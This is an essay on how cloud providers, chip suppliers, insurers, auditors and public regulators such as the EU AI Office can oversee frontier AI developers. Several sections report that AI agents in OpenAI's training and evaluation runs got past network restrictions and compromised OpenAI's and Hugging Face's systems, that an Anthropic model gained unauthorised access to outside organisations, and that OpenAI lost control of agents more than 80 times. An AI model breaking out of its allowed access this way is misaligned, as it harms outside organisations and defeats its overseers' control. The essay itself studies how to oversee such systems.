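# Private Oversight of Frontier AI: What Cloud Providers, Chip Suppliers, Insurers and Auditors Can and Cannot Do

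## Standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement, and what each requires

Private oversight of frontier AI is the attempt to hold its developers to rules through companies, professional bodies and non-profit organisations, alongside government agencies or in their absence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and training them usually takes very large amounts of computing power. Only a handful of companies develop them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

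A regulator therefore has a short list of firms to watch, but most of the information it would need is held inside those firms. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that outside knowledge of frontier development often rests on the developers' own reports, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that government is short of technical expertise in this field. These problems explain the interest in private parties. Standards bodies, evaluators and auditors, cloud providers, chip suppliers, insurers and investors routinely deal with frontier developers, and each may have something that a government agency lacks.

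### Three functions and three kinds of capacity

In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black describes regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to change the behaviour of others according to defined standards or purposes. Under this definition, the regulator does not have to be a government. The three mechanisms she names are standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification. The last two are usually called monitoring and enforcement.

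Standard-setting means specifying what a developer must do, precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether it has complied. Monitoring means finding out whether it has. Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach or making a breach impossible. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) uses a finer division of rule-making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions, but the extra items fit fairly well under these three headings.

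Standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement all require information, expertise and leverage, but in different proportions. Leverage is the ability to penalize a developer or to withhold something it needs.

Standard-setting depends heavily on expertise, as attempts to define frontier models in law show. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released the first version of o1. That model gave better answers when it had more computing power to work through a question, so the amount used in training became a weaker indicator of what the model could do. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball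 and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that anyone drafting such a threshold must answer. Does the computing power that models use to generate artificial training data count? If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If one model helps to design the next, does the second inherit the first one's status? A drafter who has never watched a training run would probably not think to ask these questions. They propose covering companies instead of setting thresholds based on the properties of models. The rules could apply, for instance, to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount.

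Monitoring requires both information and people who can interpret it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), drawing on the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Those engineers had better access than any outsider is likely to get.

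Enforcement depends mostly on leverage, which states have through law. Private schemes cannot coerce, and Abbott and Snidal find that they rely on pressure from consumers and campaigners, on commercial benefits, and on the implied threat that a government will step in if the scheme fails. Public pressure reached clothing brands such as Nike, which had a reputation to lose, but largely missed makers of plain hardware. A supplier's leverage, by contrast, depends on how badly the developer needs the goods and hardly at all on what the public thinks.

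A party can have all three parts of capacity and still be a poor overseer. The developer is the obvious example. Nobody knows more about its models or could stop them faster, but outsiders have no reason to believe its account when the truth would harm its interests. They can trust how an overseer uses its capacity only if it is also independent.

### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) replaces the usual model of regulation, in which a regulator (R) acts on a target (T), with one in which the regulator acts through an intermediary (I). An intermediary is anyone who acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors for all imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who monitor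 the imports. The regulator can also be private. Fairtrade International writes voluntary standards for producers and contracts with a separate organisation, FLOCERT, to audit them.

A regulator can work through an intermediary with or without a contract. It might, for example, require firms to publish information, expecting campaigners to read it and put pressure on the firms. The chain can also be longer, as in the food case, where one body checks the auditors who check the firms. Proposals for "regulatory markets", in which the state licenses private regulators that compete for developers' business, also involve a longer chain. Information flows back up the chain too. An auditor that finds a rule makes no sense in practice can report this to whoever wrote it, but can also slant the report in its own interest.

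Regulators use intermediaries because intermediaries have assets that regulators lack. Abbott and Levi-Faur sort these assets into operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. An earlier list, in *The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal 2009), has representativeness in place of legitimacy. Representativeness concerns whose interests a scheme represents, while legitimacy concerns whether the people affected accept it, and a body could have one without much of the other.

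Both lists group access to the target and the power to act on it under operational capacity. For frontier AI it helps to separate them into information and leverage, because an overseer often has one without the other. A chip supplier can refuse further sales even if it knows very little about how its last shipment is being used. An evaluator working inside a developer may know a great deal but have no leverage beyond refusing to sign off.

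The triangle is a diagram with states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at its corners. Abbott and Snidal place each regulatory scheme on it by how much each group shares in running the scheme, and they divide the surface into seven zones, depending on whether one group, two or all three dominate. Their main finding is that no scheme run by a single group has all four competencies. Firms know the business and can manage a programme, but they lack independence and represent narrow interests. NGOs are independent and can mobilise opinion, but they have little business expertise or money, and critics often dispute whom they represent. States know too little about business practice, and their authority weakens across borders. Abbott and Snidal therefore recommend collaboration, as in the Forest Stewardship Council, where firms and civil-society groups run the scheme together and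 each supplies competencies the other lacks.

Abbott and Snidal studied labour rights, human rights and the environment, so applying their results to AI is an extrapolation. In a footnote, they concede that developed states have most of the competencies they need for domestic regulation. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that governments are short of technical expertise, frontier AI is an exception.

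Intermediaries create problems too. Credit rating agencies, whose ratings regulators had written into bank capital rules, failed badly in the financial crisis. In 2012 a factory in Karachi burned down soon after accredited private auditors had certified it. Abbott and Levi-Faur describe four ways one party can capture, or come to dominate, another: the target can capture the regulator or the intermediary, the intermediary can capture the regulator, and the regulator can capture the intermediary. A formally independent auditor may still depend on the target for its fees or appointment. Having the regulator pay the auditor only partly solves this, because it gives the regulator leverage over the auditor. In a follow-up paper, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress the importance of who selects the intermediary and how.

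### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

Some private parties can withhold support that a company needs, as well as check and report on it. An American public company needs an accountant's sign-off before it can release its annual report, so the accountant can delay the report by refusing. Lawyers call a party that can prevent misconduct in this way a gatekeeper, whereas a whistleblower can only disclose misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither mainly responsible for misconduct nor its main beneficiaries, but who might be able to prevent it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

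The test that later writers take from his article has four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers do not already have enough private reason to refuse their support.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
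4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Such schemes fail most easily on reliable prevention, because a refusal works only if the customer cannot go elsewhere. Airlines come close to meeting this condition. Heim and colleagues note that aviation rules require airlines to verify passengers' identities and to deny boarding for specified violations. Because the rules bind airlines in general, a passenger turned away by one gains little by trying another. Prevention is harder with computing power, since a developer that loses one provider may find a second, perhaps in a country with looser rules. For this reason, Heim and colleagues say that their own scheme, in which compute providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, depends on many countries adopting it. Some developers run their own data centres, which makes the gatekeeper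 and the possible wrongdoer the same company. The scheme places no outside check on these developers unless the law also covers computing power that a company supplies to itself.

A cloud provider's willingness to enforce a standard matters as much as its ability to do so. A provider that cuts off a frontier developer loses one of its largest customers, so refusing service would be the sensible choice only if a liability rule made continuing to serve the developer cost more than losing it.

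How easily a gatekeeper can monitor a customer depends on what it has to detect. Heim and colleagues think a compute provider can probably tell, from data it mostly already has, whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used. But without direct access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot currently verify whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

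### One rule, worked through

Suppose a rule requires a developer to complete a risk assessment before it deploys a frontier model internally, for use by its own staff and systems. Internal deployment may come well before any public release.

A precise version of this rule has to define "deploys." A company might reasonably say that a model under test is not yet deployed, in which case the rule would not have covered the OpenAI incident, where the agents were in training runs and evaluations. A broad definition might require an assessment each time a researcher loads a half-trained copy to check its progress. "Risk assessment" also needs a precise definition, or a two-page memo will satisfy the rule. The people best able to define these terms work for the developers, who also gain most from loose definitions. A standards body could bring them together with outside experts, and evaluators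 could say which tests are worth requiring. Only a state could make the resulting text binding on a developer that had not agreed to it.

A breach would be hard to detect from outside. The compute provider could see that a large model was running and how much power it used, but work for the developer's own engineers would probably look much like work for paying customers, and the provider could not tell whether anyone had done the assessment. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", a family of techniques for proving facts about a computing job without exposing its data, may one day help with this. An evaluator who receives the model shortly before public release would be too late to catch the breach. Employees would know, and so might an embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of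 Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

An embedded evaluator who saw the breach would still have no way to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argue that different parties hold these with no structure connecting them. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A compute provider with no tie to the developer could cut off service, but halting one internal model this way might also take down products that millions of people use. A chip supplier could refuse the next order, but every installed chip would keep running. An insurer or an investor could make the developer pay later. The managers who approved the deployment could stop it that afternoon,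 but they are the people the rule is meant to constrain. Because an untested stop is "a claim, not a fact", Rosenbacke and colleagues would have each developer name the person who has the power to stop a deployment and show that someone has used or tested that power.

The same exercise would give different answers for a different rule. For instance, a limit on the size of training runs would suit a compute provider far better, because the provider can measure size. The table shows what each private party ordinarily brings to the three functions, though contracts and laws can widen or narrow any entry.

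| Party | Standard-setting: what it knows about the subject | Monitoring: what it knows about a given developer | Enforcement: what it can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards bodies | Their members' technical practice; how to draft requirements that different firms can apply | What participants disclose in committee | Use of the standard's name or label, where the body controls one |
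| Evaluators and auditors | Methods for testing models and reviewing safety evidence | The models, documents and staff that the developer opens to them; internal systems as well, for embedded evaluators | A report, an opinion or a signature |
| Cloud providers | How large AI jobs run on their hardware | The customer's identity and bills, the type of job and the computing power it uses | Computing power |
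| Chip suppliers | The design and performance of chips | Orders, quantities and delivery details, for direct buyers | Future chips, repairs and software support |
| Insurers | Past claims and the pricing of comparable risks | Answers on application forms, and whatever inspection the policy allows | Cover, or part of it through exclusions |
| Investors | Company finance and corporate governance | Accounts and disclosures; board papers, for those with a seat | New capital, and votes where they hold them |

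## What public regulators can do themselves

A state can demand documents, impose fines and ban a product from its market without the developer's consent. Private overseers get their powers mostly from contracts, whose terms a developer can often refuse. Government staff can also hold security clearances, which matter when a test involves classified knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons. But these powers achieve little without expert staff, who are scarce and expensive.

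### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with chemical or biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. If the Commission has a serious and well-founded suspicion of such a risk, it can demand access to the model, require extra safeguards, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that relays reporting by Politico). Officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (Associated Press, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

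A company that refuses information, access or an ordered safeguard risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An industry executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) also expects orders to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance, and argues that these could hurt more than a single fine.

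Few people exercise these powers. The AI Office had about 145 staff in early August 2026, according to a Commission official cited by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS in *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Most of them work on other things. The unit responsible for the most advanced models, A3, had 37 officials according to tportal and 36 according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Associated Press reported on the eve of enforcement that the Commission was adding 38 people, who may be new staff or may be the same unit described differently. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

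Recruitment has been slow, and Dagens PS largely blames the EU's rigid pay scales. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official who has a doctorate in neuroscience and has worked in telecoms policy and technology funding, but has no direct experience of AI safety.

The developers can pay very large sums. An August 2026 report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) put AI-related venture capital in California that year at $366 billion and linked half of it to OpenAI and Anthropic, an average of about $90 billion each. A3 has to watch both companies, along with Google and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

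The Commission has a small staff, so it has tried to get others to bring it information. Engineers and contractors can anonymously report a model provider and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint against its provider. The general complaints tool is less useful here because it excludes the obligations that apply to general-purpose models. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article based on a report by the technology site Heise. Until those facilities exist, it will depend heavily on what companies and informants choose to send.

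### The UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are closer to laboratories than to regulators. The UK institute belongs to the government's science and technology department, and CAISI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Department of Commerce. Their governments set them up to test models and develop testing methods. Neither could at first fine a developer or require it to submit a model, so both relied on access that developers agreed to give.

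This makes the UK institute a good test of whether a public body can match private expertise, because it cannot compel developers to cooperate if they find its work poor. One sign of expertise is Inspect, its open-source software for running model evaluations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public institutes provide tools like it to help other evaluators develop. But good testing software is limited evidence, because it does not show whether the institute's staff would find a danger that a developer's own researchers had missed.

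The institutes are weaker on access. Stein and colleagues classed their work in 2024 as one-off audits without continuous access. An institute would therefore miss incidents during training and internal use, such as the one at OpenAI, as would any evaluator who sees a model only shortly before release. If a developer declines the next test, an institute without legal powers has no more recourse than a private evaluator.

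### How the authorities found out

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. The company announced the incident on 21 July 2026, and public authorities became involved after that.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about a month after that announcement. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries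 of their training data.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report relayed by the blog Bot Mutiny in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and used its legal powers to get more detail about incidents it already knew of.

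If the answers are also inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the models itself. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates AI sold or used in the EU, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions inside OpenAI. Under a narrow reading, the best-equipped regulator could not regulate much of the riskiest activity.

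The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no AI statute to apply, but it can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which can include misleading customers about how safe a product is. It opened its investigation earlier in 2026, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), but sent its demands for documents only on 14 October, when the incidents were already widely known. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify. Curi's account of the contents comes from one unnamed person.

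The FTC's inquiry also extends to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Curi's source expected demands to go to outside AI organisations later. Any promise of confidentiality that a private evaluator has made to a developer does not generally override a lawful demand from the state. The FTC can therefore obtain some of what evaluators know without having their expertise, although evaluators may write less down if they expect the government to read it.

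A federal rule might let authorities learn of incidents without waiting for news reports. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group whose leaders include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them. But a developer must first recognise that an incident has happened, which OpenAI was slow to do.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly 17 weeks after the company's announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. Bonta had served a subpoena in October, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced one on 24 August.

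OpenAI told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that nobody outside the company appears to have had. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the figure is the best evidence so far that an authority with subpoena powers can learn things that private evaluators do not.

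The case is also evidence that a subpoena may produce little. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies being obstructive. It says it has engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

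California was better prepared for such a dispute than most states. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that he also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Neither step let his office continuously monitor OpenAI's research systems.

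The financial penalties could be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and it names two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misled customer separately would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes to how the company works, which could affect how it trains models. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

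### Which audits should public bodies run?

Stein and colleagues approached the division of labour by comparing nine existing audit regimes. Eight are American:

- airworthiness certification
- radio-frequency devices
- medical software
- companies' annual reports
- credit ratings of securities
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants
- cybersecurity at defence contractors
- cybersecurity in the power grid

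The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The term "audit" is used broadly to include exploratory tests and monitoring as well as checks against a fixed standard.

For each regime, Stein and colleagues asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it, and compared the answers with features of the industry. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were poorly understood, developers' claims were costly to verify, and the audit exposed sensitive information. They call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also did more where a few firms dominated the market, since there were fewer audits to carry out.

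In aviation, public officials are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. Accounting also relies largely on private auditors, because many companies need audits and the methods are well established.

For frontier AI, the answer under this logic depends on the type of test. A black-box test examines only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also examines its internal workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in grey- and white-box tests for critical risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Government-appointed specialists could work alongside them. A private market under public supervision could handle standard black-box benchmarks, reviews of a company's governance and most security audits.

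Auditors chosen by developers should not take part in the critical tests, because they depend on those developers for their next contract. Public bodies can lack staff and move slowly, but Stein and colleagues accept these drawbacks because there are few frontier developers to examine.

One estimate is that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU would need hundreds of public audit staff. It scales the staffing of existing US regimes to a generative AI industry with $25 billion in yearly US revenue, a 2024 figure.

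| US audit regime | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio-frequency devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

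The scaled numbers are fragile because they depend on how industry size is measured. The nuclear estimate is very large because Stein and colleagues divided about 36 officials by the size of the nuclear cybersecurity market, roughly half a billion dollars, rather than by the revenue of nuclear power. For aviation, they divided about 1,800 officials by $63 billion in aircraft revenue. The method also implies that an AI industry with twice the revenue needs twice the auditors, even if the same five companies train all the frontier models. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough and acknowledge that the demand for audits may not scale with industry size.

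The second estimate, which adds up individual tasks, is more persuasive. It covers one model or one significant update and assumes that policymakers judge the risks to be high. Four kinds of work would each take 10 to 100 people a month: expert attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour, tests with extra tools or access to the model's internals, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. The total is 40 to 400 person-months, which would occupy all 37 of A3's officials full-time for about one to eleven months. A governance audit, by comparison, needs only a few people for a few weeks.

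### How far the comparison with other industries carries

The nine cases do not establish how critical frontier AI is. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on a set of factors that included criticality, and averaged the scores. Accounting came out at 1.43, aviation at 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66. They gave AI a range of 1.7 to 2.86, from a little above accounting to above nuclear cybersecurity. Their case for direct public testing therefore depends on first judging that AI's risks belong near the top of that range. The incidents of 2026 support that judgment for cyber risks, since models harmed outside organisations while their developers were still testing them, but they provide much less evidence about biological risks.

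The study also describes who conducts audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. A regulator can be heavily involved on paper and still depend on the company where technical knowledge matters most. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has many staff and strong powers, yet it delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees. Boeing employees did some of that work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A small AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate.

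Regulators can also examine an aircraft or a medical device before release and block it if necessary, and most of the danger from these products comes after release. Frontier AI can do harm earlier, as OpenAI's agents did during training and testing. Nuclear power is a closer match because a plant is dangerous whenever it operates, which is why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. A public equivalent for AI would need staff inside the developers who understand research systems that change far more often than a reactor does.

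Regulators may be able to pay enough to hire typical deep-learning engineers, but may find it harder to hire the few people with experience of frontier training. In 2024, Stein and colleagues found average American salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers, depending on the source, compared with $130,000 to $171,000 for engineers who work on medical software. The Food and Drug Administration fills more than 70% of its device-auditing teams with technical specialists. But the salary averages cover the whole labour market, and probably understate what people with frontier experience can earn.

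The kind of agency also matters. Stein and colleagues reproduce a count by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo of agencies' lawyers and staff who monitor companies. Monitors made up 98% of the combined total at the Food and Drug Administration and 3% at the FTC. The FTC can compel testimony and bring a case, but it has almost no staff to inspect companies on site. Making it responsible for overseeing frontier AI without changing its staff would probably mean more investigations after something has gone wrong.

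In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and healthcare, public bodies first spent years learning from companies' information. They used what they learned to write more standardized guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. With frontier AI, private evaluators are gaining practical experience while many public bodies are still hiring. Stein and colleagues would therefore require auditors, as well as developers, to share information with the public body. Officials would learn more from evaluators' regular reports than from an occasional subpoena, provided that the evaluators had enough access to produce useful findings.

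## Who writes the standards

An auditor needs a standard to check against, while an evaluator can test a model and describe what it does without one. Most of the documents that could serve as standards for frontier AI started out voluntary. Developers, evaluators, formal standards bodies, the US government's standards institute and a panel chosen by the EU's AI Office have all written some. A voluntary text becomes binding only when a law, a contract, an insurance policy or a government purchasing rule refers to it.

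### Formal bodies and NIST

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee of national standards bodies. A member proposes a project, and if enough others agree, experts nominated by the members prepare drafts. Each national body then has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Many of the experts work for companies, partly because companies can pay for them to attend years of meetings.

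This process produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. A company can get a certificate by showing that it has a policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The standard sets no limit on the capabilities of the company's models.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do similar work through a committee, JTC 21, although larger countries' votes count for more. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Companies that don't follow the standard can comply in other ways, but they have to prove that they do.

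JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if they had passed an earlier one, and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. Even if they are ready on time, these standards would do little for frontier AI, because they mostly concern "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

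The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafts a text, collects public comments and publishes, without having to wait for national bodies. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) describes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST released in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", a company should document its tests, list the risks it has decided not to measure and explain why it left them out. A company could therefore follow the framework without measuring a serious risk, as long as it wrote down a reason.

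Laws and contracts can give NIST's documents legal force. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 gives a company a defence in some cases if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. The US Department of Defense writes NIST's cybersecurity requirements into its contracts, so a supplier that ignores them risks losing the work. A government that buys AI could do the same with an AI standard. Insurers can also make following a standard a condition of cover, including a standard they helped to write.

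### Developers' own frameworks

Developers have written the most specific texts on when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Nobody outside the company votes on its framework, and the company can rewrite it at any time. For example, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, in August 2025, had none. By then, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

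The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a trade standards body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes the Forum's mandate as advancing the science of AI safety and helping organisations share information. In a report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says they can confirm a developer's results, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. Its members have experience with such assessments, but the report recommends them "where appropriate", and each developer decides when that is.

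California's SB 53 has since given frameworks some legal force. Large frontier developers must publish one and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. This encourages them to keep their promises, but also to promise less, because a company that writes "we will pause" is much easier to fine than one that writes "we may consider pausing".

### What the framework scores measure

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas:

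- risk identification, such as finding new kinds of risk and working out how they could cause harm
- risk analysis, such as setting a maximum acceptable risk and measurable warning levels
- risk treatment, such as security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring
- risk governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them

Each criterion had a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a framework had to state the most harm the company would risk for each type of risk, perhaps measured in economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and then two more reviewed everything. The study gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

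| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
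| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better now. It shows that at least one company was willing to make each of those commitments, but not that a single company could make all of them.

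A low score is good evidence that an outsider can't use the framework to predict what the company will do or to show that it broke a promise, but much weaker evidence that the company is careless. The study covers only the frameworks, so a company with strict internal practices and a thin document scores badly, while one that writes detailed promises and ignores them scores well. A framework also gets credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything. Telling these cases apart would take an audit.

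The benchmark is contestable. It comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of this study. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta beat Google DeepMind by one point in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company replaced its framework in February 2026.

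### Evaluators' drafts

Evaluators have written standards for their own work. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025.

It followed this with an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators in their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that:

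- evaluators be independent, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest
- companies embed several organisations and let them report disagreements
- evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited redactions
- companies not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings
- evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work

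More than 200 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run organisations that do this kind of work or would like to. They know better than most what an evaluation needs, but they also stand to gain if companies have to pay for more evaluations.

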